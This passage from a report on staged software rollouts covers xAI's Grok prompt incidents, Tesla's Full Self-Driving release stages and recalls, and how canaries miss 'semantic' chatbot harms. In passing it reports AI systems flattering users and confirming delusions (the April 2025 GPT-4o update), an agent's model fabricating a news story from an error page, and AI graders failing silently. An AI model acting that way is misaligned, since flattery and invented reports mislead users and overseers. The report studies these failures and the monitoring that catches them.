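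A small first stage would have greatly reduced the number of bad replies. If xAI had sent the July change to 1% of requests and still taken 16 hours to react, Grok would have produced about as many bad replies as it did in ten minutes at full traffic. But xAI relies partly on user complaints, which would probably have arrived more slowly with a hundredth of the replies, so somebody would have needed to read the canary's answers. In May, a reader would almost certainly have noticed the problem within a few dozen replies. In July, the bad replies depended more on what other people had written in the thread, so a small sample might have looked normal. MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, a response to the May incident, recommends treating prompts with the same rigour as models and making canary releases the default for both.

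### What xAI has done since

xAI continued to correct Grok through quick changes to its prompt. About a week after the July incident, as Willison (2025) recorded, it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another edit told it not to search the web for facts about its own identity, because it had been giving its surname as Hitler. xAI later had to extend that instruction with the words "even when asked". The public record shows the new wording but not whether xAI tried it on a small share of users first.

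xAI did stage the release of a new model in November 2025. *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a two-week "silent rollout" to a growing share of traffic on X, Grok's website and its phone apps. In blind comparisons with the previous model, the new model's answers won 64.78% of the time. xAI can therefore stage a rollout on the same service that failed in July. But the announcement concerns a model, and the only rollout result it gives is which answers were preferred, which doesn't rule out a few appalling ones.

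xAI's written policies rely heavily on watching the public service. In its first risk framework after the July incident, xAI (2025) described public interaction with Grok on X as a way to find and reduce risks faster. Publicity does help people to spot a bad answer, but if a change goes to everybody at once, all users are exposed and no control group remains. In December, xAI (2025) added reviews of test results before deployment and alerts based on public comments. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June lists events that may lead to a new evaluation, including an updated model, a serious incident, or a new use of the model that materially increases risk. It says that xAI may shut a system down temporarily, but it describes no staged rollout for prompts or for the code around the model.

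That omission matters more because the same framework lists system prompts as a safeguard, which xAI uses to tell models to refuse dangerous requests. An unstaged edit could therefore weaken a safeguard for every user at once.

xAI has a mixed record on publishing its prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company with regularly releasing the full text, while Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading models. But in September 2026, the GitHub page of xAI still gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update. Either the prompts had not changed in ten months, which seems unlikely, or the public copy was out of date.

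### When a fix cannot wait

Urgency is the usual defence of unstaged channels, and it is a good reason to have an emergency path. If a security firm takes four days to update its sensors for a new attack, its customers are exposed for four days. But urgency doesn't excuse the failures above, which came from ordinary changes sent through fast channels. CrowdStrike released its July file "as part of regular operations", to collect data on possible new attack techniques. Google's policy spread in seconds because of how the company manages quotas. xAI described its July change simply as an update.

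Whether to skip the first stage depends on the harm caused by waiting and the risk that the fix is itself faulty. Suppose a fault harms 1,000 people an hour, and a first stage would delay the fix by 15 minutes. Waiting harms about 250 more people. If the fix has a 1% chance of breaking the service for a million people, and the first stage would reveal this, skipping it harms 10,000 people on average. Assuming the two harms are equally serious, the stage is worth the delay. If the original fault were harming 100,000 people an hour, the delay would harm 25,000 more people, and skipping the stage would be the better choice.

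Even then, turning the faulty part off or going back to the previous version may be better than rushing out a fix. The previous version has already run at full scale, so a firm can usually restore it everywhere at once, though it still needs to check what has been saved, since Front Door's "last known good" settings were faulty. A new fix, such as OpenAI's emergency change to ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025, is another release and has no such history. xAI could have switched Grok off in the morning, when it first saw the replies, and looked for the cause afterwards.

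An emergency path can keep a first stage that lasts minutes rather than hours. The CrowdStrike and Google faults both caused crashes as soon as the software used the new data, and Front Door's Food Taster caught a deliberately bad update within seconds. For a prompt, a firm could send the change to 1% of users for 15 minutes while several people read the answers. They would miss rare faults but would have caught Grok's repeated references to South Africa.

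The firm also needs to prepare the reversal before it releases the fix. Google had built a "red button" into its new quota check, so engineers could turn off the failing code without writing a repair first. The reversal also has to work on machines that have already failed. CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its file did not work on those machines. A second person can approve even an urgent change within minutes, but the software has to require that approval, because someone bypassed xAI's review process in May.

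Once the emergency is over, the firm should put the fix through the normal stages, with the older version as the control. It should also count how often it uses the emergency path, because a path used every week for routine changes needs the full set of stages. Customers can also have some control over rollout. CrowdStrike now lets them choose when and where new content arrives, so a customer who fears a crash more than a new attack can wait.

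## How Tesla stages its driving software

Tesla sends new software to its customers' cars over the internet (an "over-the-air update"). Its most ambitious driving software is Full Self-Driving (FSD), a paid feature that steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets. Despite the name, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla classes FSD as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere), which means the driver remains responsible for everything the car does.

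A bad release of FSD can cause a crash rather than the failed requests that a bad website release produces, so Tesla has a strong reason to begin with few cars. It also has an advantage over most software firms, because a person in each car watches the software and can overrule it. Tesla has depended on that person from the start. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* describes a letter of November 2020 in which Tesla told California's regulator that drivers had to handle whatever the beta, or test version, could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and debris on the road.

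### From employees to the fleet

Tesla releases a new version of FSD to its test drivers and other employees first, then to customers with early access, and then to the rest of the fleet in increasingly large groups. The most detailed official record of the early stages is a memo by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates self-driving cars in the state. The website PlainSite obtained the memo through a public records request.

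The memo in California DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021) summarises a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021. 824 vehicles were then testing the city-streets version of FSD. Employees had 753 of them (91%), and people outside the company had the other 71. The testers lived in 37 states, though most were in California, and had driven over 153,000 miles with the feature, or about 186 miles per vehicle.

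Tesla planned to expand the group to about 1,600 by the end of that week. The new testers would include people whom existing testers had referred. Tesla would vet them with insurance telematics, or driving data, from the cars registered in their names. It had phoned each earlier tester to explain what the software could and could not do, but it was preparing a video for the next 800.

Musk had already announced on Twitter that the group would double and that the next version would go to ten times as many people. Tesla told the DMV that any further growth would need to be "aligned with Elon Musk". The company also said that its engineers drove the cars every day before releasing an update to customers. But the memo mentions no measurable standard, such as a maximum error rate, that the software had to meet before the group could grow. Google's definition of a canary process requires that link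 between evaluation and release. Tesla may well have had internal limits, but Musk had announced the next two stages before anyone could know the results of the current one.

The time between stages has varied widely. Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, quotes an estimate that version 11 took about three months to go from employees to customers. Version 12.5 took about ten hours to go from employees to selected outside testers, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla begins the rollout of FSD v12.5 to employees*. A ten-hour employee stage can reveal a version that fails on most drives, but it's far too short to catch faults that depend on weather, traffic or unusual roads.

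Version 14 followed the same order. Version 14.1 left Tesla's internal testing in October 2025. About two weeks later, version 14.1.3 went to the usual early-access testers and, on the same day, to some ordinary owners. According to Tesla Oracle, it reached about 0.4% of the fleet. In February 2026, version 14.2.2.5 went first to a small batch of cars with Tesla's newer computer, according to *Tesla FSD V14.2.2.5 Arrives for AI4*, a blog post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. Version 14.3.2 moved beyond the early-access group in late April. Basenor's *Tesla FSD V14.3.2 Rolls Out* (2026) reports that it reached about 15% of cars within 24 hours, in three waves.

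These percentages all come from TeslaFi, Tessie and Teslascope, services independent of Tesla that owners connect to their cars to record drives and updates. Teslascope's *Update Rollout* (2026) shows how little data such figures can be based on. For one build in June 2026 it recorded 145 installations: 2 on 11 June, then 5, 26, 59 and 51 on the next four days, and 2 on 16 June. These counts look like a wave, but almost 98% of the cars were in the United States, and all of them had the newer computer. A tracker can show roughly when a release widened, but its percentages describe only owners who signed up, and the figure for the whole fleet could be quite different.

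At the end of June 2026, Tesla began releasing version 14 Lite for about 4 million older cars whose computers cannot run the full version. Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 'Lite' rollout to HW3 cars* reports that it went first to an early-access group of influencers and drivers with high Safety Scores, Tesla's rating of how safely they drive. The wider release was due over the next few weeks. *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, dates the start of the Lite rollout to late July, but may mean the wider release.

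Tesla made the Lite version by training a model for the older computer to imitate version 14, which runs on the newer one. The older computer has about an eighth of the memory bandwidth and works with different cameras, so the Lite model could fail in situations that version 14 had handled. Months of driving on newer cars could not rule that out, so Tesla was right to start again with a small group.

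Tesla started version 15 with a different group of cars: its robotaxis, which are modified Model Ys that carry passengers with nobody driving. In July 2026 Tesla said they were already using an early build with about 40% of the planned improvements. The first customers received version 15 on 21 November, and Tesla planned a wider release for December, according to *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026). The robotaxi fleet is small and Tesla chooses where it operates, but this order meant that unfinished software went first to the cars with no driver to correct it.

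### Whom the early cohorts represent

A driver with a high Safety Score probably notices danger sooner than most people and takes over faster. Giving these drivers the software first makes sense because it protects everyone else on the road, but it also makes the software look safer than it will be with ordinary owners.

Suppose FSD makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, and that careful testers catch 99% of these mistakes while ordinary owners catch 95%. The testers would crash once every million miles and the ordinary owners once every 200,000. The crash rate would rise fivefold as the release widened, even though the software had not changed.

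Early testers are also unusually keen on Tesla. Many are employees, and others are influencers who attract viewers by showing new versions early. In 2021 existing testers helped choose the next ones. Secrecy has sometimes limited what outsiders could learn from them. Teslarati reported an estimate that the first wave of version 12 could include 16,500 to 20,000 vehicles. Everyone in that wave was under a strict non-disclosure agreement and could lose their job or their place in the programme for breaking it.

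Enthusiasts' reviews are also weak evidence because they can rest on short drives over different roads. After three hours with version 14.1.3 in and around Boston, the influencer Sawyer Merritt wrote that he hadn't needed to intervene and that version 14 was ready for wide release. He found it smoother than version 14.1.2, but he had driven that version only in southern New Hampshire, where he considered the roads easier. The new version may really be smoother, especially since it seemed so on harder roads, but three hours is far too little driving to show whether a car is safe.

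Even a large group of testers can miss a local fault. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that several cars using FSD had run a red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. If no tester regularly drives through that junction, the fault can go undetected through every early stage. A random 1% of owners would cover the country's roads more evenly than a group concentrated in California, but it would still include few people who use any particular junction.

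Hodgson uses the term "canary release" only for releases to random cohorts, so Tesla's early stages are not canary releases by that definition. The later waves may be closer to random, but the trackers' data cannot show how Tesla picks the cars.

The choice of control matters as much as the choice of testers. A canary for driving software would compare the new version with the old one on similar roads, with similar drivers, during the same weeks. Tesla's public safety figures mostly compare FSD with human driving, and that comparison, however accurate, cannot show whether this month's version is worse than last month's. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports Tesla's claim that cars using FSD have one major collision per 5.3 million miles, which is better than the average for human drivers. Critics reply that people use FSD mainly on easy roads such as motorways.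 Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for European approval, partly addresses this by separating the results by type of road and by period, though the company acknowledges limits to how far it can separate them.

### What a driver's takeover measures

Crashes are too rare to judge an early stage by. In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and had a perfect safety record. If a certain kind of crash has not happened in *n* miles, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Here that gives

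3 / 380,000 ≈ 1 / 127,000,

or one crash per 127,000 miles. The record is therefore consistent with a fleet that crashes about 40 times as often as the figure Tesla gives for FSD under supervision. It's equally consistent with a much safer one.

Takeovers happen far more often. A driver who brakes or turns the wheel to correct FSD prevents whatever was about to happen and also tells Tesla that something seemed wrong. Web server operators don't get this kind of feedback on the answers their servers return.

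According to the California DMV memo, testers in 2021 could send Tesla comments by email or letter, and Tesla also tracked every failure and every time the feature was switched off. CJ Moore, one of the Tesla representatives on the call, called these events "disengagements". Tesla collects video of each event, then labels and categorizes it so that engineers can use it to improve the software.

Tesla needs the labels because a takeover alone doesn't show whether the driver avoided a collision, disliked the route or decided to stop for coffee. If Tesla counted all three alike, a version with better navigation but worse braking could look like an improvement. Version 14.3.2 added "Navigation" to the list of intervention reasons. Basenor says these reasons explain why the car asked the driver to take over. Whether the driver or the car supplies the reason, a separate navigation category makes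 it easier to count the dangerous cases separately.

Tesla calls those cases critical interventions and says version 15 has reduced their rate by a factor of 25. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company has not disclosed the starting rate, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Faisal cites an Electrek estimate that version 15 would need a critical intervention about once every 50,000 miles, which implies about once every 2,000 miles before version 15.

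If those rates are right, Tesla could confirm the improvement within a few days. Suppose 1,000 early-access cars each drive 40 miles a day with FSD, for a total of 40,000 miles. Tesla would record about 20 critical interventions a day at the old rate and fewer than one at the new rate. But at one major collision per 5.3 million miles, the same cars would average more than four months between major collisions.

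A takeover records a mistake only if the driver notices it, has time to act and disapproves of what the car is doing. NHTSA's inquiry into traffic violations concentrates on the first two conditions. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) describes crashes in which cars drove into a junction against a red light, in at least some cases after stopping completely. A driver who sees the car stop at a red light has every reason to think it has recognised the light. The document also describes lane changes into oncoming traffic that gave the driver little notice or chance to intervene. In such cases, Tesla may learn of the mistake from a crash instead of a takeover.

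The signal also becomes less reliable as the software improves. At 50,000 miles between critical interventions, somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would need to make one about every four years. Few people can stay fully alert for an event that rare, so drivers will probably miss more of the remaining mistakes. Moore told the DMV that a higher level of automation would require one or two million miles per driver interaction. At the time, all the cars in the pilot had together driven less than a sixth of one million miles.

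Nobody in Tesla's Cybercab can take over the driving, because the car has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, and plans to add vehicles and places gradually. Tesla can still stage such a rollout, but it needs a way to judge the software other than by driver takeovers. One early complaint from outside the company was a petition, received in September 2026, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones and links to three videos as evidence, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the cars broke the law while driving smoothly and reporting no fault.

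### False braking in October 2021

Two recalls of FSD software, three months apart, show which problems Tesla can and cannot catch in its early release stages. In the United States, a recall is a formal process for correcting a safety defect, and it applies even when the fix is a software update that requires no action from the owner.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes what happened after the company released a new build to the FSD beta group late on Saturday 23 October 2021. By the next morning, customers were reporting that their cars had sounded collision warnings or braked hard for no reason. Sudden braking is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time.

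Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. By that evening engineers could reproduce the fault at will, had found its cause and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday Tesla decided to issue a formal recall. When it filed the report on Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 vehicles had the corrected software or a later version.

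The fault was in the connection between two chips. One of them can sleep to save power while a parked Tesla monitors its surroundings in Sentry Mode or waits to be called in Summon Standby Mode. When the car woke up, the new build could break communication between the chips. The neural networks that interpret video then ran irregularly and could misjudge the speed of other vehicles, so the car braked for a collision that was not going to happen.

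An engineer who installed the build and immediately test-drove the car might never have seen this fault, because the car first had to sleep and wake. Leaving a few hundred cars parked overnight was a much better test. Tesla's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed that December, corrected the number of vehicles to 11,728 and counted 39 customer reports over two days that were or might be related, about one for every 300 vehicles. If Tesla had sent the build only to the 753 employees' cars from the March pilot, and their drivers had reported problems at the same rate, it could have expected two or three reports, with about a 92% chance of at least one. A smaller first stage would therefore probably have caught the fault and spared about 11,000 other cars.

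The response depended on customers, who complained on a Sunday morning, and on engineers, who read the complaints and decided what to do. An automatic trigger like those AWS uses might have acted during the night, since false collision warnings are easy to count. But Tesla's measures included turning off automatic emergency braking, which left cars without a real protection until Tesla turned it back on. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the fault.

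### Rolling stops, 2020 to 2022

On 20 October 2020 Tesla gave its beta testers a function called "rolling stop". At a junction where every road has a stop sign, the car could roll through at up to 5.6 miles per hour. US traffic law requires drivers to stop at these signs, though many only slow down.

This was no accident. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

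- the driver had enabled the function in the settings;
- the car was approaching a junction with stop signs on every road;
- it was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour;
- it detected no relevant moving cars nearby;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

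The rolling-stop function stayed in use for 15 months. Tesla met with NHTSA to discuss it on 10 and 19 January 2022, and decided on 20 January to recall the software and disable the function. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, about 65 times as many as were in the pilot in March 2021. Each expansion of the beta had given the function to more drivers. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries, warranty claims or field reports related to the function.

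The early stages did not stop the function because there were no field reports about it. Drivers complain about phantom collision warnings because the warnings surprise them, but Tesla had designed the cars to make rolling stops for drivers whose settings allowed it, and many of those drivers probably drove that way themselves. They had little reason to take over, so Tesla had few takeovers to label, and a comparison with cars that lacked the function would have shown no increase in malfunctions. The software worked normally, and the harm lay in what the manoeuvre meant to other people at the junction, which makes it a semantic harm.

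Tesla could have counted the junctions that its cars crossed without stopping, because the software detected stop signs and measured the car's speed. But Tesla had already decided that rolling stops were acceptable under the seven conditions, so it would not have treated the count as evidence of a fault. A longer soak period or a larger cohort would have produced more rolling stops without raising more objections. Someone outside the programme, with the authority to apply a different standard, had to end the practice.

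Musk maintained that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. He had some evidence, since Tesla knew of no collision in 15 months and the function was limited to slow, apparently empty junctions. But the safety of the manoeuvre depended on the car's ability to see everyone there. A stop gives both the car and a cyclist it has overlooked another second or two to react. The volunteers had agreed to watch the car closely, so their clean record is little evidence of how often that extra time would matter if millions of ordinary owners had the function.

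### What regulators require

US regulators do not approve each FSD update before Tesla releases it. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. In California, Tesla would need a DMV permit to operate cars at Level 3 or above on public roads. Tesla classes FSD as Level 2, so it could test the software on customers without a permit. The DMV only asked questions and urged Tesla to explain the software's limits clearly.

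A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA what the defect is, how many vehicles have it, how it came to light and how the company will fix it. It must also notify the owners. Tesla scheduled its letters about the false braking for 28 December 2021, two months after it had repaired nearly every car. In *Important Safety Recall*, its letter about the rolling stop, Tesla told owners it had decided that "a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists". That is hard to reconcile with Musk's remark.

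These duties create a public record even when the company has already corrected the fault over the air. Without the two filings, outsiders would not know how quickly Tesla reversed the false braking or how long it had allowed the rolling stop. Having to report a dangerous fault also gives a company more reason to ask why its early rollout stages missed it.

NHTSA has tried to prevent such unreported repairs in its current inquiry. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla to list every software change that relates to traffic violations, including those planned for the next 120 days. For each change, Tesla must say whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons. NHTSA has a practical reason to ask, because it understands that Tesla has already acted to correct the problem at the junction in Joppa.

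China controls updates earlier in the process. In February 2025 its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to register over-the-air updates with the authorities before sending them out. Tesla also needs approval there before it can offer the full version of FSD to customers. Sina reported that, as of September 2026, only employees could use version 14.2 in China. The group had grown from a few dozen people to several hundred, and each had to pass a training course and sign a confidentiality agreement. Customers who had paid 64,000 yuan (roughly $9,000) for the package were still waiting, and some had asked for refunds. Under this system, customers' cars don't get a new version until the regulator is satisfied, but until then Tesla learns nothing about how ordinary Chinese owners would use it.

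The US inquiry into traffic violations began on 7 October 2025 and covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. By December it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and 4 media reports, and had added questions about violations at railway crossings.

Tesla had difficulty finding the relevant cases in its own records. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) reports Tesla's explanation that a search for words people might use to describe a traffic violation returned many unrelated items, so staff had to read each one. In January 2026 they still had 8,313 records to review and could process about 300 a day. NHTSA extended the deadline for most of the answers to 23 February. The search covered complaints and incident reports, so it does not show how well Tesla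 labels its video of takeovers. But Tesla presumably would not have needed five more weeks to produce the number if it had already been counting traffic violations across all its sources.

A separate inquiry into how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust has gone further. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla had already updated the software for poor visibility, but the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes under review, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. A successful update can end an inquiry. In April 2026, after Tesla changed the software, NHTSA closed its inquiry into a feature for moving the car remotely, as Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature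 After Software Updates* (2026) reported.

In early September 2026, the inquiry into traffic violations had been open for eleven months and was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process. The agency had not ordered a recall.

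## What makes a harm semantic, and which assumptions it breaks

A harm is semantic when it lies in what an output means or leads to, while the software that produced it reports a normal, successful response. Tesla's rolling stops were one example.

A chatbot causes a semantic harm when the service delivers an answer normally, with a success code, on time and in the expected format, but somebody is worse off because of what the answer says or what a person does after reading it. Server measurements can't show whether anyone is worse off, so someone has to read the answer or find out what happened afterwards. The harm is still semantic if a firm's separate grader flags the answer, because the definition concerns the software that produced the answer, not later checks on it.

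### From a crash to bad advice

The definition is easiest to test on a series of faults that runs from the obvious to the nearly invisible:

| What the user gets | What the server records | Who could recognise the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, because the program crashed | An error | The monitoring system, at once |
| A correct answer after 40 seconds | A success with a long response time | The monitoring system, at once |
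| Garbled text | A success | The user or a simple text filter, at once |
| A fluent wrong answer | A success | Someone who knows the facts or looks them up |
| Flattery that confirms a delusion | A success | A clinician or relative, perhaps after many conversations |
| Advice that does damage weeks later | A success | Possibly nobody until the damage appears |

Crashes and slow replies are not semantic harms, because engineers can count them without knowing what any reply said. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* counts a request as failed if the server returns an error code, returns a success code with the wrong content, or breaks a policy such as a promise to answer within one second. Google says only tests of the whole system can detect wrong content. An engineer can write such a test for a price list, where the right answer is known in advance, but not for everything people ask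 a chatbot.

Error codes therefore don't detect garbled text, even though its harm is not yet semantic. A page of random characters arrives with a success code, but it rarely misleads anyone, and a short program can detect most garbled text by looking for unknown words or endless repetition. The user gets no usable answer, much as in a crash. A single wrong digit in a dose of medicine is also a corrupted output, but it reads normally, so it belongs with the fluent wrong answers.

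*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers 22 incidents over eight weeks in one system of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. One incident is a good example of a fluent wrong answer. A logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news. The language model that read the page wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. There was no evidence of such a crisis. The original fault had an error code, but the model turned it into a believable story before anything reached the user.

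A wrong answer of this kind at least conflicts with facts that somebody could check, but flattery may not. "You have noticed something that other people miss" is harmless to a student who has found a misprint, but dangerous to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell which case it is, and the user may be delighted with it. Harm that appears later is even harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a plausible schedule for coming off a medicine, and she relapses a month later. Even a doctor who read the answer that day might have approved it.

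Engineers use the term "silent failure" more broadly. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) applies it to any fault that returns a success code and passes the standard health checks. One example came from testing a gateway, a program that passes requests between applications and AI providers. Two tasks read the same conversation history and each added a message, but the second task to save erased the first one's message. The model then answered correctly from an incomplete history. The fault did not show up in error rates or response times, and the researchers noticed it only because a separate test of how well the model kept up its persona gave unexplained low scores.

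A fault like that becomes a semantic harm if the lost message mentioned an allergy, for example. Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures in these systems are silent, but their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, and both researchers work for a company in the gateway business. They left the category for the model's own behaviour empty because they could find no case that was documented well enough.

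### The argument for canaries in five premises

A canary release protects users from a bad version if all of the following are true:

1. The harm changes something that the firm measures.
2. It does so before the canary ends.
3. It happens within the canary cohort.
4. The firm can attribute it to the new version.
5. Returning to the old version ends it.

A web server that fails 20% of its requests satisfies all five premises within a minute. If a harm is unmeasured, late, outside the cohort or impossible to attribute, it won't set off the trigger, and the rollout will continue to 100%. If only the last premise is false, as with the computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed, the canary is still worth having because it limits how many people are harmed.

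### Measuring what an answer means

Crash counts and response times don't change when a chatbot starts flattering users instead of correcting them. Measures of user approval can even improve while the answers get worse, as happened with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. Ordinary quality scores can also miss faults. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) summarises a study by Pandey of seven kinds of fault in AI agents, in which no standard metric detected more than two. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

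A canary could catch semantic faults if the firm added a program that reads the answers and turns those faults into a metric the usual trigger can act on. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. It tested AI agents by deliberately feeding them wrong information in a valid format. Systems without a verifier, a component that checks the answer, passed on an undetected error 13.2% to 17.6% of the time, compared with 0% for systems with one. But the faults were generated from a fixed set of templates, and a bad answer from a new chatbot won't necessarily resemble any of them.

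The verifier can also fail silently. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an observer for the agent system that produced the Hugging Face story. The observer applies fixed rules first and then a language model. It had ten silent failures during development. For example, it contaminated its own evidence file, did nothing in a mode meant to enforce its verdicts, and twice reported faults in a mechanism that was working. The paper concludes that an AI judge inherits every type of failure found in the system it judges. That is a strong claim to base on one system, but the ten failures do show that a firm has to test its grader as well as its model. A firm that adds a grader also still needs the ordinary metrics, because the observer had nothing to read in 16 of the incidents, such as one in which a gateway failed silently.

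### How thinly the harm is spread

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The figures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) are:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
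| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap. The suicide figure for messages is broader than the one for users because it also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that all the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

These shares are small, but if a service with 100 million weekly users sends a new version to 1% of them, the canary still includes about 700 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 with signs of suicidal planning. However, OpenAI counted signs in conversations, not harms. Many of these people would have been in distress even without a chatbot, and some may have got help from it. A new version is responsible only for the change it makes to what happens to them, which the figures don't measure.

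Rarity also makes measurement unreliable. OpenAI compares detecting these harms to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 100 of a million messages from the canary (0.01%) show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 messages correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

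Now suppose the old version replies badly to 10% of the real cases and the new version to 20%. In equal samples, the control has 9 bad replies and the canary has 18. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about 5 by chance, so a difference of 9 is suggestive at best. If the grader also wrongly marks 5% of the replies to the false cases as bad, that adds about 50 to each count. The counts become 59 and 68, and the chance variation rises to about 11, which is larger than the difference and hides the doubling in bad replies.

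With 100 million messages on each side, the same rates would give 5,900 and 6,800, a difference about eight times the chance variation. So only a very large service has enough traffic to detect the difference. OpenAI, for example, estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in live traffic. But a larger sample doesn't help if the grader errs in the same direction every time, for instance by rating the new version's flattery as highly as the user does. There is also no undisputed standard for correcting the grader. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

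### Damage that appears after the canary ends

Google advises that a canary last at least as long as one unit of the service's work, since jobs such as video encoding can take far longer than loading a web page. For a chatbot, that unit might be one answer, but a delusion or dependence can develop over weeks of conversations in which any single message and its reply could look fine. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that signs of such risks can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations".

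Engineers who work on prediction models call the real outcome the ground truth. The ground truth for a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand is known tomorrow, but the ground truth for a chatbot's marriage advice may never be known, since the user has no reason to report back. A user who stops using the service after a disaster also looks the same as one who stops out of boredom.

A staged rollout can be almost irrelevant when ground truth arrives late. If a new version's advice does damage three weeks after it is given, the first evidence in Zhao and colleagues' five-day rollout would arrive on day 22. By then every user would have had the new version for 17 days, and most of the damage from those days would not have appeared yet.

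The firm could extend the canary to a month, but it would then have to release less often or run several canaries at once, which Google strongly advises against. It could instead release on schedule and keep a small random group on the old version for several months. That group would serve as a control, so the firm could eventually discover what the new version had done, but this would not prevent the harm. The third option, probably the most practical, is to act on an early sign of the late outcome, such as a grader's score for flattery, though somebody has to collect late outcomes at least once to find out whether the sign predicts them.

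### An experiment with late answers

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues tested how a canary performs when the ground truth arrives late. They used simple models that sort each record in a stream into a category, such as the type of forest on a plot of land. The correct category arrived only after another 800 records. Eight of the 13 streams were real, on subjects including weather, flights and electricity. The researchers made the other five by adding changes or corrupted data to real streams.

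The streams change over time, so a model trained on old records tends to become less accurate. The researchers' policy retrains the model when it has detected a change, has enough correct answers to learn from, and has measured a fall in accuracy. If only some of these conditions hold, it raises an alert instead. Each retrained model then goes through a two-stage canary. It first handles one record in five until 300 of those have correct answers, then every record until 600 more have them. If the new model does clearly worse than the old one, the policy restores the old one.

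The researchers compared this policy with six others:

- never responding to a change;
- retraining on a fixed schedule;
- retraining whenever a detector signals a change;
- doing the same but only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost;
- adding the canary to detector-based retraining;
- raising alerts without retraining.

They scored each policy by its net utility:

correct predictions − *C* × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks),

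where *C* is the cost of one retraining, measured in wrong predictions.

In a further test, they removed the canary from their own policy. With *C* at 1, a low setting, net utility rose on 11 of the 13 streams, fell on one, and stayed the same on one where the policy never retrained. On the forest stream, the gain was about 14,000 over 581,000 records. Adding the canary to detector-based retraining similarly lowered net utility on 11 streams and raised it on one.

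The main reason is that the canary rejected many retrained models that would have been improvements. It was also slow. The two stages took about 3,700 records, including a 1,600-record wait for late answers. The electricity stream changed roughly every 1,700 records, so a new model was out of date before its trial ended.

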